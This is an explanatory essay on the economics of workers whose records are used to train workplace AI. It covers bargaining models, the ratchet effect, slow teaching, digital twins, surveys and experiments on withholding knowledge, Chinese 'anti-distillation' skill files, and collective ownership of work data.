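Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this for data that are substitutes, meaning that workers' contributions overlap and each adds less once the AI has the others. The more her colleagues have taught the AI, the less a worker harms her own future wage by teaching it too, while she still loses just as much by hiding her skill. Her incentive to share it therefore rises when her colleagues share theirs and falls when they withhold.

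Hiding becomes riskier as the workforce grows. In the example, a worker who hides 40 units gains 4 if all her colleagues do the same and loses 8 if even one reveals everything. Hiding is therefore worthwhile only if she is at least two-thirds sure that they will all hide too. If each colleague has a 5 percent chance of revealing everything, perhaps because he is about to retire or likes the new tool, hiding is worthwhile with seven colleagues but not with eight.

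A different problem arises when the AI's quality depends on the sum of both workers' contributions. Suppose each unit contributed adds 0.3 to its quality, so that full disclosure by both workers still produces an AI of quality 60. The table gives each worker's second wage minus any hiding cost.

| Choices | AI copies the best worker | AI adds up both contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Both reveal everything | 20 each | 20 each |
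| Both hide 40 | 24 each | 24 each |
| Only one hides 40 | 12 for the one who hides, 20 for the other | 18 for the one who hides, 26 for the other |

If the AI copies the best worker, two workers who trust each other can both hide their skill, and neither has a reason to stop. If it adds up both workers' contributions, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by revealing everything whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both hid. Hiding one unit of skill costs a worker 0.2 but raises her own wage by only 0.15, with another 0.15 going to her colleague.

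*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes experts worldwide as being in a similar position. They would gain as a group by keeping their data scarce, but they have no way to coordinate. The paper calls this the Experts' Dilemma. It also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts produce the data needed to automate similar tasks just by doing their work, including when they supervise AI agents. When thousands of people contribute to one model, each gets only a tiny share of the combined benefit from hiding skill but bears the full loss from hiding her own. An assistant trained mainly on one company's top performers is closer to the case in which the AI copies the best worker.

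### When the first wage is also negotiated

The first wage has stayed at 50 so far, but in the full model the two sides bargain over it too. An employer that expects a worker to hide part of her skill won't pay her for all of it, and a worker who knows her records will lower her pay next year will ask for more now.

With a lone worker, the firm has no AI unless she works in the first period. If she doesn't, each side gets only its 50 in the second period. If she works and hides 40 units, she produces 60 and hiding costs 8, so together they gain 52. The cut to her second-period wage doesn't affect this total, because the firm keeps whatever she loses. They split the 52 equally, so each gets 50 + 26 = 76 over the two periods.

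The first wage has to be 52 for her to reach 76. It covers her 26, the 8 she spends on hiding, and the 18 the AI lowers her second wage by. The table compares this with other possibilities for the same worker.

| Situation | First wage | Second wage | Hiding cost | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unaware of the AI, she reveals everything | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 130 |
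| She hides 40, first wage fixed | 50 | 32 | 8 | 74 | 78 |
| She hides 40, first wage bargained | 52 | 32 | 8 | 76 | 76 |
| A contract makes her reveal everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If a contract could oblige her to reveal everything, she would get 80 in the first period, including 30 to compensate in advance for the later cut. Both sides would do as well as they did without AI. The firm can't agree to that, because once the 80 was settled she could gain 4 by hiding. It therefore pays only 52, and her ability to hide leaves her 24 worse off. If hiding cost more than 0.3 per unit, she would reveal everything, the firm would know it, and both would be back at 100.

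This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as the AI is less skilled than a lone worker, it adds nothing to total output, and the gain from employing her in the first period is k − c(k), which is less than θ whenever she hides any skill. Hiding therefore leaves both her and the firm worse off than they would be with no AI, provided each has some bargaining power.

Cullen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of workers under stricter conditions. Workers must be able to hide all their skill at no cost, each worker's disclosures must improve the AI, and the AI must never surpass any of them. Every worker then hides everything, so the firm produces nothing in the first period and has no AI in the second. If each worker has a skill of 100 and bargaining shares are equal, each worker gets 50 over the two periods instead of 100, and the firm also gets 50 per worker instead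 of 100. No real job allows that much hiding, since a support agent who showed no skill would solve no problems. But the lone worker's case shows that partial and costly hiding can still harm both sides.

The firm gains from AI when workers don't know what their records are for, when they can't practically hide their skills, or when the AI is better than the firm's weaker staff. A worker can sometimes gain too if her data is essential to an AI that will raise output in many other positions, because her first wage may be high enough to outweigh the later cut. In other cases, a firm may do better to promise that it won't train on its workers' data. In the lone worker's case, that promise would raise both totals from 76 to 100, as long as she believed it.

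#### The first wage with two workers

Having a colleague weakens the worker's bargaining position in the first period as well as in the second. If the AI copies the best worker, she can no longer threaten to deprive the firm of it, because her colleague's records would produce the same system. If both reveal everything, each gets 50 in the first period and 20 in the second, for a total of 70. Neither can demand in advance the extra 30 that a lone worker could have. Experts face the same problem when they try to charge a data vendor for lost future income and many others can supply the data.

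If both workers hide 40 units, the firm expects less output and the bargained first wage falls to 34. Each worker's total is then 34 + 32 − 8 = 58, which is 12 less than if both had revealed everything, because the lower first wage makes them bear part of the loss from the output they withhold. The firm gets 94 per worker, less than the 100 it would have without AI. When the first wage was fixed, hiding together made each worker 4 better off.

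Workers can still get stuck hiding their skills. Once wages are set, a worker who expects her colleague to hide does best by hiding too. If both reveal everything, the firm gets 130 per worker, and its entire gain over the no-AI case comes out of their pay. Cullen and colleagues suggest collective ownership of work data as a solution.

### The ratchet effect

Workers had a reason to hold back long before anyone could train an AI on their records. If a machine operator who usually makes 100 parts a day makes 120, his manager may decide that the job is easier than it looked and expect 120 from then on. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

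Martin Weitzman published a well-known model of it in 1980. In a simple version, a worker earns a bonus b for each unit above a target, and the next target rises by a fraction λ of any excess. One extra unit today earns the bonus once but makes later bonuses harder to earn, by amounts that fade as the target adjusts. If r is the interest rate per period, the extra unit is worth

b × r / (r + λ)

Suppose a worker earns a $10 bonus for each unit above a target, the target rises by half of any excess, and the interest rate is 5 percent. An extra unit is then worth only 91 cents to a worker who looks ahead, so he or she will hardly bother to make it.

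In both the ratchet effect and the AI model, the problem arises because the employer can't promise to ignore what it has learned. A firm that could commit to fixed targets, or to next year's wage, would get full effort in both cases. But the threat to the worker is different. RTÉ reports that in 1913 Henry Ford had supervisors with stopwatches time his workers at Highland Park to a tenth of a second. Ford could learn how fast a job could be done, and so how much to demand, but he still needed somebody to do it. An employer with a good enough recording of skilled work may need the worker less. A machinist could also escape a raised target by finding a job where nobody had timed him, but a support agent's answers stay in the assistant after she leaves.

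### Experts who teach slowly

Human trainees, like AI systems, could replace the people who teach them. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) studies an expert who trains a novice with no money. The novice can leave at any time and use what he has learned, so if she taught him everything on the first day, he could leave without paying her. She therefore teaches him a little for free and takes what he produces as payment. She teaches him the rest gradually, so he stays to learn more.

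In this model the expert could pass on all her knowledge at once, so any delay is strategic. The length of the delay follows from a short calculation. To keep the novice just willing to stay, the value of what he knows has to grow at the interest rate, r. If training lasts T years, he must start with a fraction e^(−rT) of full knowledge, measured by what he can produce with it. The expert's total takings in today's money are then

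T × e^(−rT) × one year's full output

Longer training gives the trainer more years to collect the novice's output, but the novice has to start with less skill and so produces less. The best length for the trainer is 1/r years, where r is the interest rate. At 10 percent, that is ten years, and she collects the equivalent of 3.7 years of full output. She would collect 3.0 years' worth if training lasted five years and 2.7 if it lasted twenty.

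The novice's starting level is then always 1/e, or about 37 percent of full output. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo 2017), the published version, calls this the "1/e rule". Patience lengthens the training, which would take twenty years at an interest rate of 5 percent, but the novice eventually learns everything.

*Working to Learn*, by Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, finds that slow teaching persists even when the learner has a lot of bargaining power. In their model, the expert teaches as fast as possible at first and slows down later, while the learner's pay rises. They compare this to doctoral students, who get much of their training in the first years and then have to work as research and teaching assistants.

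Much of this reasoning doesn't apply when experts train an AI system. Experts teach apprentices slowly because apprentices can't pay in advance, but a developer with billions of dollars can. Teaching slowly also requires the expert to control the pace. A lawyer can't ration her knowledge of leases if 200 other lawyers are teaching the same model, and an employee can't if her employer records everything she does. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert keeps what the novice produces during training, but the support agent gets nothing for the problems her firm's assistant solves.

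A worker with 30 years of work ahead of her might reveal her skill gradually instead of hiding part of it permanently. A model with only two periods leaves out this choice.

People may also be more reluctant to teach a machine than a colleague. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated work task and asked whether their organisation could reuse the knowledge they had contributed. Among those told that human professionals would reuse it, 96.8 percent (about 30 of 31) agreed, compared with 76.7 percent (about 23 of 30) among those told that an AI system would.

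In their comments, people in the AI group worried more about being replaced. That fits the theory, since an apprentice becomes one competitor, while a company can run many copies of an AI system. But the researchers didn't test which feature of AI made people reluctant, and nobody's real job was at stake. Most participants agreed even when the recipient was an AI.

### When the AI also helps the person who trained it

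A worker might teach an AI system because it could make her better at her job, an obvious reason that Cullen and colleagues leave out. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, modelled a worker who can train a "digital twin", an AI system that imitates her way of working. The twin can raise her chance of doing a task well, reduce the effort it takes, or both. It can also improve the results her manager gets without her.

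The manager sees whether the task turned out well but not how hard she worked, so he pays a bonus for a good result. Let π₁ be the chance of success if she makes an effort alongside the twin, π₀ the chance if she leaves everything to the twin, and c the cost of her effort. She will make the effort only if the higher chance of a bonus is worth it, so the smallest bonus that works is

t = c / (π₁ − π₀)

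This leads to an odd result, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Effort costs $10 throughout.

| | Before training | Twin improves most on its own | Twin improves most alongside her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with her effort | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Success without it | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Bonus for a good result | $25 | $33 | $15 |
| Her average pay minus effort | $5 | $17 | $4 |
| Stakes needed for the manager to keep her | $38 | $89 | $21 |

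The worker earns most when the twin gets better on its own. Her effort then adds only 30 percentage points to the chance of success, so the manager has to offer a large bonus to motivate her. When the twin mainly helps her do better work, her effort raises the chance of success by more, so a small bonus is enough.

The last row shows how a worker can train her own replacement. When the stakes (the difference in value to the manager between a good result and a bad one) are $60, he would keep her before any training, but he would rather use a twin that succeeds half the time for free than pay her bonus. A worker who expects this stops training the twin before it gets that good. According to Wu and Sundararajan, the risk is greatest in low-stakes work such as background illustrations and smaller in work such as surgery, where even a slightly higher failure rate does great harm.

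An easier job can also leave her worse off. If training the stronger twin cut the cost of her effort from $10 to $2, her bonus would fall to about $7 and she would clear about $3, less than she made before training it. So she may have less reason to improve a twin that saves her a lot of effort.

Wu and Sundararajan also consider a worker who thinks only about the current period. Her contract is already fixed, so she trains the twin as far as she can, and the manager may replace her with it in the next period. They find that the training with the largest immediate benefit to the worker also tends to carry the greatest risk of replacement. If the twin goes out of date, the manager may have to rehire her to retrain it, and do so again each time it deteriorates. She would keep some income, but only intermittently.

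This model and the one by Cullen and colleagues lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of twin workers should build. In wage bargaining, a worker gets a share of what she adds to the AI, so she wants it to raise her own output more than it raises what the firm can produce without her. In the earlier example, where the AI could produce 60 alone, it would have to raise her output from 100 to 160 to keep her second wage at 50. Li's advice in the Financial Times, quoted by MIT News, is closer to this view. She suggests workers build complementary skills or find ways to "scale their expertise through AI systems".

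Wu and Sundararajan's result depends on the assumption that a manager cannot observe effort and pays only for outcomes. That might describe a salesperson on commission, but it poorly describes an hourly contractor whose computer runs monitoring software or a salaried employee who negotiates pay once a year.

### Workers with little future pay to protect

In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers withhold their skills only to protect their second wage. A freelancer who has already been laid off has no such wage to protect, so Katya, who trained a model to do the content marketing work she had lost, could gain nothing by hiding how she had done that work.

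People who still have jobs are in between. Let s be a worker's estimate of the chance that next year she will still be selling the same skill to an employer that uses the AI. In the lone worker's example, each hidden unit brings her 0.3 × s on average and costs her 0.2, so hiding makes sense only if s is above two-thirds. Someone who expects to retire, change occupation or lose her job anyway may as well reveal everything. A firm that announces large layoffs might therefore get more candid records from people who are sure they are leaving, unless resentment makes them less cooperative.

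An expert hired to produce training data may have plenty of future income, but it comes from someone other than the company buying the data. A property lawyer who writes rubrics for an AI developer, for example, earns her living at a law firm. Her rubrics can lower her salary there only if the finished model reaches the firm and makes lawyers easier to replace. If thousands of others supply similar data, holding back her expertise protects her no better than refusing the job would, and careless work may lose her the data job.

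Even employees may overestimate what they can achieve by hiding their skills. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers the objection that AI vendors train on the whole world's data, so the ten senior people at any one firm add almost nothing. If the firm's AI gets nearly all its ability from outside, β is close to zero for each of them and hiding is pointless. The objection is weaker for an assistant built around one company's own customers, systems and policies, because only that company's staff can teach the assistant about them.

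Hiding skill could also backfire by lowering the employer's opinion of the worker. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the firm bargains over her full skill of 100 even after she has shown only 60. A real manager might believe that 60 is all she has. With an AI of quality 36, her second wage would then be half the difference between 60 and 36, or 12. After the cost of hiding, she would have 4, compared with 20 if she had shown everything. Hiding is safer for people whose ability is already well known, such as an agent with years of high rankings, than for new employees.

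Hiding a skill could also mean giving up an AI assistant, a risk that Ekelhart and colleagues raise. If this cost the lone worker another 5 in lost bonuses, her gain of 4 would become a loss of 1.

Being able to work for another employer could give the worker some protection. Cullen and colleagues assume that a worker who doesn't reach a deal earns nothing. If she could earn 45 elsewhere, she would have that 45 instead of 20 even after revealing everything, and her gain from hiding would shrink from 4 to 1.5. This works only while the AI stays inside the firm that trained it. If a vendor sells the same system to every employer in the field, her other offers fall as well.

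The model therefore applies best when an employer is building its own AI and the employee has a proven skill, years left in the job and few colleagues who know the same things. It applies much less well to most people who work for data vendors, though *The Capability Transfer* suggests how some of them could gain more influence. If every firm relies on a shared AI model and stops developing its own experts, only the vendors' contractors and people who still do the work unaided will be left to keep that AI model up to date. In a field with few such people, each would be closer to the position of the lone worker, whose refusal leaves the buyer with no AI.

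## Evidence that workers hold back what they know

In theory, some workers gain by hiding part of their skill. The most direct test of whether they do comes from Cullen and colleagues, who recruited American employees who also answer surveys on Prolific, the British data-work platform. When the researchers explained that AI systems learn from records of people's work, participants became less willing to share or sell their own. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less complete, and there is even less evidence about the contractors who supply data vendors.

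### Two videos and a $10 offer

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch one of two short animated videos. Both explained that AI could answer customers, file expense reports and make slides, and that it might replicate some of the viewer's own tasks. Only one added that such systems learn from recordings of people doing the work. Any difference between the groups should reflect that information, not just a general fear of AI.

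The March 2026 version of the paper covers 971 participants. After the video, the researchers offered them a $10 bonus for their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 41 percent of those who had heard about AI training declined the offer, compared with 25 percent of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between groups of this size. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at the existing pay rate.

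The explanation therefore changed about one in six people's decisions. A quarter of the uninformed group refused anyway, perhaps for privacy reasons, and most of the informed group still took the $10.

The September 2025 draft, with 1,039 participants, relied mainly on what workers said they would do. The researchers asked about five ways of sharing knowledge with an employer. The withholding index, which is the average refusal rate across the five, rose from 12.8 to 17.2 percent, a relative increase of 35 percent. They also asked how people would change their work if their employer monitored it. A measure of sandbagging based on those answers rose 19 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 6 percent fall to a 43 percent rise.

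| Share of workers who said they would | Not told about AI training | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Refuse to record a demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Refuse extra monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Refuse to share work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Refuse to share their personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
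| Do worse work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Use recorded work systems less if monitored | 18.2% | 22.9% |

Of the individual increases, only the one for documentation is statistically significant at the usual level. Still, the informed workers leaned towards hiding their work, and were hardly any more likely to say they would do it worse. An employer might get a normal day's output from such workers but a less complete record of how they produced it.

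More than 80 percent of participants said they knew things their employer had not written down, in areas such as client relations and project management, so most of them would have something to leave out.

Refusing on a questionnaire has no consequences, and someone who says she won't document her job may do it once her manager asks. People who turned down $10 made a real choice, giving up about what the 2025 sample's hourly workers earned in 23 minutes. But they were withholding only survey answers, whereas the questionnaire asked about people's main jobs, where they have far more to protect and far more to lose by annoying their employer.

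In the 2025 draft, the researchers also requested real data without offering payment. They asked to use that day's survey answers for AI development, and about 95 percent of the uninformed group and 92 percent of the informed group agreed. Many more people refused in the later version, even though the researchers offered to pay. Past survey data may have seemed more personal than one day's answers, and the offer of money may have made people suspect that their data was worth more. The researchers changed both the sample and the request between versions, so comparing them can't show which change mattered.

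#### The price when others can supply the data

Participants in 2025 also said how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute follow-up survey that would help build an AI model of their background and preferences. The uninformed group wanted $49 on average, and the informed group wanted $13 more. The researchers warned roughly half the participants, again chosen at random, that they might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among those warned, the uninformed group wanted $37 and the informed group only $4 more.

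Neither the $13 nor the $4 was statistically significant, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The warning lowered the uninformed group's price by about $12 and the informed group's by about $21. Judging by the draft's standard errors, chance would not normally produce drops that large. Hearing that others could supply the data apparently changed people's prices more than hearing what the data was for.

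This makes the refusals harder to interpret. In the formal model, a worker gains almost nothing by withholding data that many others can replace. A survey taker is in roughly that position, so if she cared only about her future income, she would take the $10. Some participants may have overestimated how much their answers mattered, and others may have objected on principle or reacted to the tone of the video. The 2025 script told viewers that employers own the data and that AI can keep using their expertise after they leave, while the other script had no comparable lines. The experiment is good evidence that people sell less readily once they know about AI training, but weaker evidence that they do so to protect their bargaining position.

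#### Professionals asked to release their own work

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, which found that professionals were less willing to share their work with AI than with people, used tasks closer to real jobs. A human resources specialist, for example, had to handle an employee's confidential complaint about a manager. Participants wrote what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. The researchers asked for permission to reuse this material only afterward, when participants could still refuse but could no longer do the task badly on purpose.

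The largest gap was in written reasoning, which 20 of 30 people released to AI and 27 of 31 released to human professionals. That gap could be due to chance, but written reasoning would also contain much of an expert's judgement. The researchers then asked about adding the material to an actual repository, and the answers were broadly similar. People in the AI group said they would be more willing if they received credit and could later correct or withdraw their contributions.

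### Machine shops and handovers

In 1944 the sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in an American machine shop. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes how workers there held back output. The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed a minimum hourly wage. On easy jobs, operators could have earned well above $1.25 an hour, but they stopped at about that level because they expected management to cut the price per piece if they turned in more. Some finished their quota early and idled for the rest of the shift.

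The operators also limited what the company could learn about a job. When a time-study man came to set a price, they ran their machines slowly and added unnecessary movements. An experienced colleague scolded Roy for working too fast before the timing. The workers spoiled the measurement and kept the faster method for themselves, and an employer that records staff to train AI might face a similar problem.

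Operators in Roy's shop sometimes worked slowly to protect future pay, but on difficult jobs they took it easy because they couldn't beat the guaranteed wage however hard they tried. Output was low in both cases. Roy could tell them apart because he worked at the next machine and did the same thing himself. His account covers a single shop, but unlike the surveys, it describes behaviour. The operators could also see who was working too fast and tell him to stop, which few data contractors can do.

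Employers have also paid people to pass on what they know just before dismissing them. In late 2014 Disney told about 250 technology workers in Florida that it would lay them off. The New York Times reported that some had to spend their last three months training replacements from outsourcing firms, and that most of the replacements had come from India on temporary visas. Former employees described the experience as humiliating. The reports don't show how well the workers taught. Anyone who deliberately left things out had a good reason not to tell a journalist, and Disney could check that the sessions took place more easily than it could check that they covered everything.

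### Doctored skill files in China

The clearest recent case of organised withholding began with skills, which are packages of written instructions and examples that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of work. Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models in late 2025, and other developers adopted the format. On 30 March 2026, a Chinese developer released colleague.skill, free software that turns a worker's messages and documents into a skill that imitates the worker. The World of Chinese (2026) reported that in five days the software gained more than 6,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a measure of developers' interest.

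Employers were already asking for similar material. Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes companies that want staff to turn their experience and intuition into prompts and workflows, so the work can continue after they leave. The practice extends beyond China. An engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told the magazine that their team's experience already went into skills for reviewing code.

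Within a week of colleague.skill's success, another developer released anti-distillation.skill. Distillation is the technical term for training one model to copy another, and Chinese office workers now use it for copying a person. An employee gives the software a document her employer has asked for. It replaces the most valuable points with what Caixin Global calls "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the original for her.

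In an invented example, an engineer's note warns colleagues to restart the payment system before the database, because the reverse order charges some customers twice. The doctored version tells them to restart the systems in the appropriate order and check the results. Nothing in it is false, and a manager who doesn't know the system would have trouble spotting what is missing.

A related program, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers to sort their skills into standard procedures, which they hand over, and harder-to-replace judgement, which they keep.

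Anti-distillation.skill attracted more than four million views, which suggests people were curious about it, but nobody has published a count of employees who submitted doctored documents or a test of whether the resulting AI agents worked any worse. Many people were also sharing colleague.skill as a joke about never again having to worry when the most knowledgeable person in the office resigned. An employer with years of an engineer's chat messages may already have the advice the engineer left out.

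Other workers cooperate. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that a former employee of a gaming media company in Shandong agreed to leave behind an AI version of himself, which answers routine questions and prepares presentations, though a source at the company said it isn't as smart as he is. In PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, Shujing He says there seems to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. The anti-distillation tools therefore show that some workers want to withhold what they know and have an easy way to do it, but they don't show that withholding is common.

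### Surveys of knowledge hiding

Management researchers define knowledge hiding as deliberately concealing knowledge that someone else has asked for. *From Synergy to Strain*, published in December 2025, lists pretending not to know, changing the subject and making excuses as typical forms.

Researchers typically ask employees how much they fear that AI will threaten their careers and how often they hide knowledge at work. Employees who report more fear usually report more hiding. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* cites a survey of 311 Chinese employees in which those who were more aware of the threat reported more hiding.

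Researchers disagree about why workers hide knowledge. *Understanding knowledge hiding under technological turbulence caused by artificial intelligence and robotics* concludes that they do it mainly as a strategy to make automation fail and so reduce their risk of being replaced. The survey of 311 employees instead suggests that they do it because they feel less able to engage with their work, which sounds more like exhaustion than strategy. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* adds that employees can come to feel that knowledge belongs to them even when they don't legally own it. A questionnaire showing that worried people hide more fits all three explanations, so the claim that workers are trying to sabotage automation goes well beyond the evidence.

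Timing is another problem, because a bad week can affect both answers when people report their fears and their behaviour on the same form. *Linking organizational AI adoption to employee knowledge behaviour* reduces this risk by surveying 324 research and development staff in China at three separate times. It can't rule out that some people report both more fear and more hiding because they are more mistrustful in general.

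These studies also mostly concern hiding knowledge from colleagues. A worker who wants to keep knowledge out of an AI system might still help colleagues in person but write nothing in the company chat, and she would score as a willing sharer on a standard questionnaire. Because people are more willing to share with humans than with AI, these surveys could miss much of the withholding that matters for training data.

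In a 2025 survey by the AI company Writer, 31 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The survey's examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, so a worker who ignores a chatbot because it makes mistakes would count without having hidden anything. Writer also benefits when executives worry about resistance, because it sells products and services meant to help companies adopt AI.

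### Do paid contractors hold back?

Prolific's survey takers are themselves paid data workers, so the $10 experiment is the closest thing to a test on contractors. But participants could refuse openly and lose only the bonus. A lawyer who works 15 hours a week for a data vendor at $80 an hour would give up $1,200 a week by quitting. To keep that income while holding back what she knows, she would have to submit work that looked complete but left out her best ideas.

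Many contractors may have a motive to hold back what they know. In a survey of American data workers published by the union CWA, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who interned at a large Chinese technology company, told Caixin Global that people who train AI might make themselves obsolete. Her task was to teach a model to write animation scripts with a human touch, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself.

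The belief that refusing changes nothing is probably a contractor's strongest reason to do the job properly, because it is often correct. In the earlier example with thousands of possible substitutes, the worker's expected loss from a 100-hour project was only $50, so holding back could save her at most $50. She would lose $300 if a reviewer rejected a single two-hour task, paid at $150 an hour, for having too little detail.

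People who badly need the money, as laid-off professionals often do, are least able to take that risk. Pride in their work also discourages workers from holding back. Katya enjoyed her short-lived project, and a doctor who writes rubrics for health advice may not want to leave out a warning sign that could save a patient.

Resentment might still lead some contractors to hold back even when they gain nothing by it. *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004), by the economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas, examines a long dispute at a Firestone tyre factory in Illinois. Defects were especially common in tyres made when the company was demanding concessions, and again when returning strikers worked alongside their replacements. The study doesn't show whether workers were careless, distracted or deliberately doing bad work, but it suggests that people who feel badly treated can do worse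 work even when that gives them no clear bargaining advantage. A vendor that suddenly cuts its rates may run a similar risk.

Experts can also withhold what they know by never applying for the work. A tax specialist who expects 25 more years of good income may ignore data vendors' advertisements, while a retired one signs up. The vendor's data would show no sign of sabotage, but the buyer might have to pay more for tax expertise or do without knowledge of the most recent practice.

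Employees may be unwilling to provide data even if they don't openly refuse. In an OECD survey cited in a 2025 draft by Cullen and colleagues, three-quarters of American firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools, and nine in ten of those firms gave workers no way to opt out. Ajunwa, a legal scholar, calls the coercive collection of such data for automation "captured capital". Staff who can't refuse object through petitions, as at Meta, or through quiet evasion, which researchers rarely observe.

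None of these studies compared what a contractor knew with what she handed in. That comparison is difficult because a missing criterion looks the same whether the expert hid it, forgot it, ran out of time or let a chatbot write the rubric. A vendor could address this problem by showing half its contractors a video about how developers use their work, paying both halves the same, and having specialists grade the results without knowing who saw the video. Vendors already have the necessary contractors and reviewers, but one that discovered widespread withholding would have little reason to tell its customers.

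## Bargaining alone and bargaining together

A worker can refuse to let anyone train on her work unless she is paid more, but the buyer can usually ignore her if other people can supply similar data. The refusal is much harder to ignore when all of those people join in. Actors and some journalists have won terms by acting together. People who work for data vendors have won much less, and in the United States those who work as contractors take a legal risk if they agree with each other on a price.

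### Two workers with the same skill

Suppose an employer has two workers who each produce 100 a year and are paid half of that, 50. The employer could train an AI system on either worker's records, and the system would produce 120 a year in each job. A new law lets each worker decide whether the employer may use her records.

If one worker refuses, the employer trains the system on her colleague's records and still gets 240 from the two positions. Her consent adds nothing to the employer's output, so she has no gain to share. Her colleague has the same problem. Both can end up with no pay, although the employer could not have built the system if both had refused.

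Now suppose they bargain as a pair, and the employer gets neither their labour nor their records unless it reaches a deal with both. Without a deal it produces nothing, and with one it produces 240. The workers' half is 120, or 60 each.

This agrees with what Cullen and colleagues prove in the 2025 draft of their paper on workers who train their employer's AI. When each worker owns her records, her wage in the second year is

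w = γ × (output with her − output without her or her records)

where γ is her share of the gain from a deal, one half in this example. Showing more skill can only increase the first amount, so she no longer has a reason to hide any. But when workers' records overlap, the amounts they add separately come to less than the records are worth together, and the employer keeps the difference.

Her pay therefore depends heavily on how much the records overlap. The table applies the formula to two workers who each produce 100.

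| AI built from one worker's records | AI built from both | Each worker's wage, selling alone | Each worker's wage, bargaining together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 90 | 120 | 25 | 60 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 160 | 70 | 80 |

In the last two rows, the records don't overlap. Selling alone pays more than the original 50 only in the last row, where the AI is much better than either worker. In the row above it, if a worker refuses to sell, an AI of quality 60 trained on her colleague's records can still fill her position.

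Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership can leave every worker worse off than they would be without AI, even if workers have all the bargaining power. Their proof requires at least three workers with the same skill and an AI that copies the best record. With two workers, each has some leverage in the first year, before the records exist. If the employer hired just one of them, she would be its only source of data and could charge 70 the next year. The employer will pay to avoid that, so the first year's wage rises from 50 to 85. With a third worker this leverage disappears, because turning one away still leaves two competing sources.

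The next table shows the results for three workers over two years.

| Rule | Worker's first year | Worker's second year | Worker's total | Employer's total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train on work records | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Each worker owns her records | 50 | 0 | 50 | 170 |
| Workers own the records jointly | 50 | 60 | 110 | 110 |

Joint ownership is the only one of these rules that leaves both sides better off than they would be without AI. The employer would still prefer separate deals, which bring it 170.

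Banning the use of work records protects wages but gives up the extra output from AI. In the model, this amounts to banning AI, because the employer has no other source of data. The researchers described a looser ban to survey participants, under which developers could still hire people specifically to produce training data. Demand would then partly move from by-product data to commissioned data. Workers would at least know what they were selling, but they would face the competition among suppliers that holds down vendors' rates.

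Workers tend to prefer individual ownership, the rule that leaves them worst off in the example. Among participants who had learned how AI uses work records, 64 percent supported it according to the draft's chart, or about 70 percent according to its text. About 46 percent supported each of the other two rules. Joint ownership had the most opponents, at 17 percent. Few people were willing to give up pay for any of the rules. Just under 10 percent would take a pay cut of a tenth or more to own their data individually, and 8 percent would do so for joint ownership.

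Participants may have had sensible reasons that the model leaves out. A worker who owns her data can withhold it for privacy reasons without asking her colleagues, and she doesn't have to trust them to divide the money fairly. In the model, a union is a single party whose members never disagree.

### Why contractors start from a weak position

Workers have to find one another and know what they are refusing before they can refuse together. Katya's managers called the buyer "the client", and non-disclosure agreements discourage contractors from sharing what they know with one another. A lawyer who doesn't know which model she is training can't judge what her work is worth to the model's developer, or tell whether people at another vendor are doing the same job for the same buyer.

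Projects can end before anyone has time to organise, as Katya's did within days. Since a few AI developers provide most of the vendors' revenue, a contractor who leaves one vendor over its terms may end up working for the same developer through the next vendor.

The law is another obstacle. American labour law protects employees who organise and bargain together, but not independent contractors. Antitrust law generally treats contractors as separate businesses, so 200 property lawyers who agreed not to work for less than $200 an hour could face a price-fixing claim. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a dispute over pay, reasoning that they were selling their labour even if they were contractors. That ruling binds only courts in its own region. The European Commission is more permissive, and its 2022 guidelines let many self-employed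 people who work alone bargain collectively.

#### Suits over pay and status

Some contractors have asked courts to rule that they were employees. Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to cut or deny their pay when a task ran over its time limit. He also alleged that Scale periodically took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

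California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition is especially hard for a data vendor to prove because its usual business is making training data.

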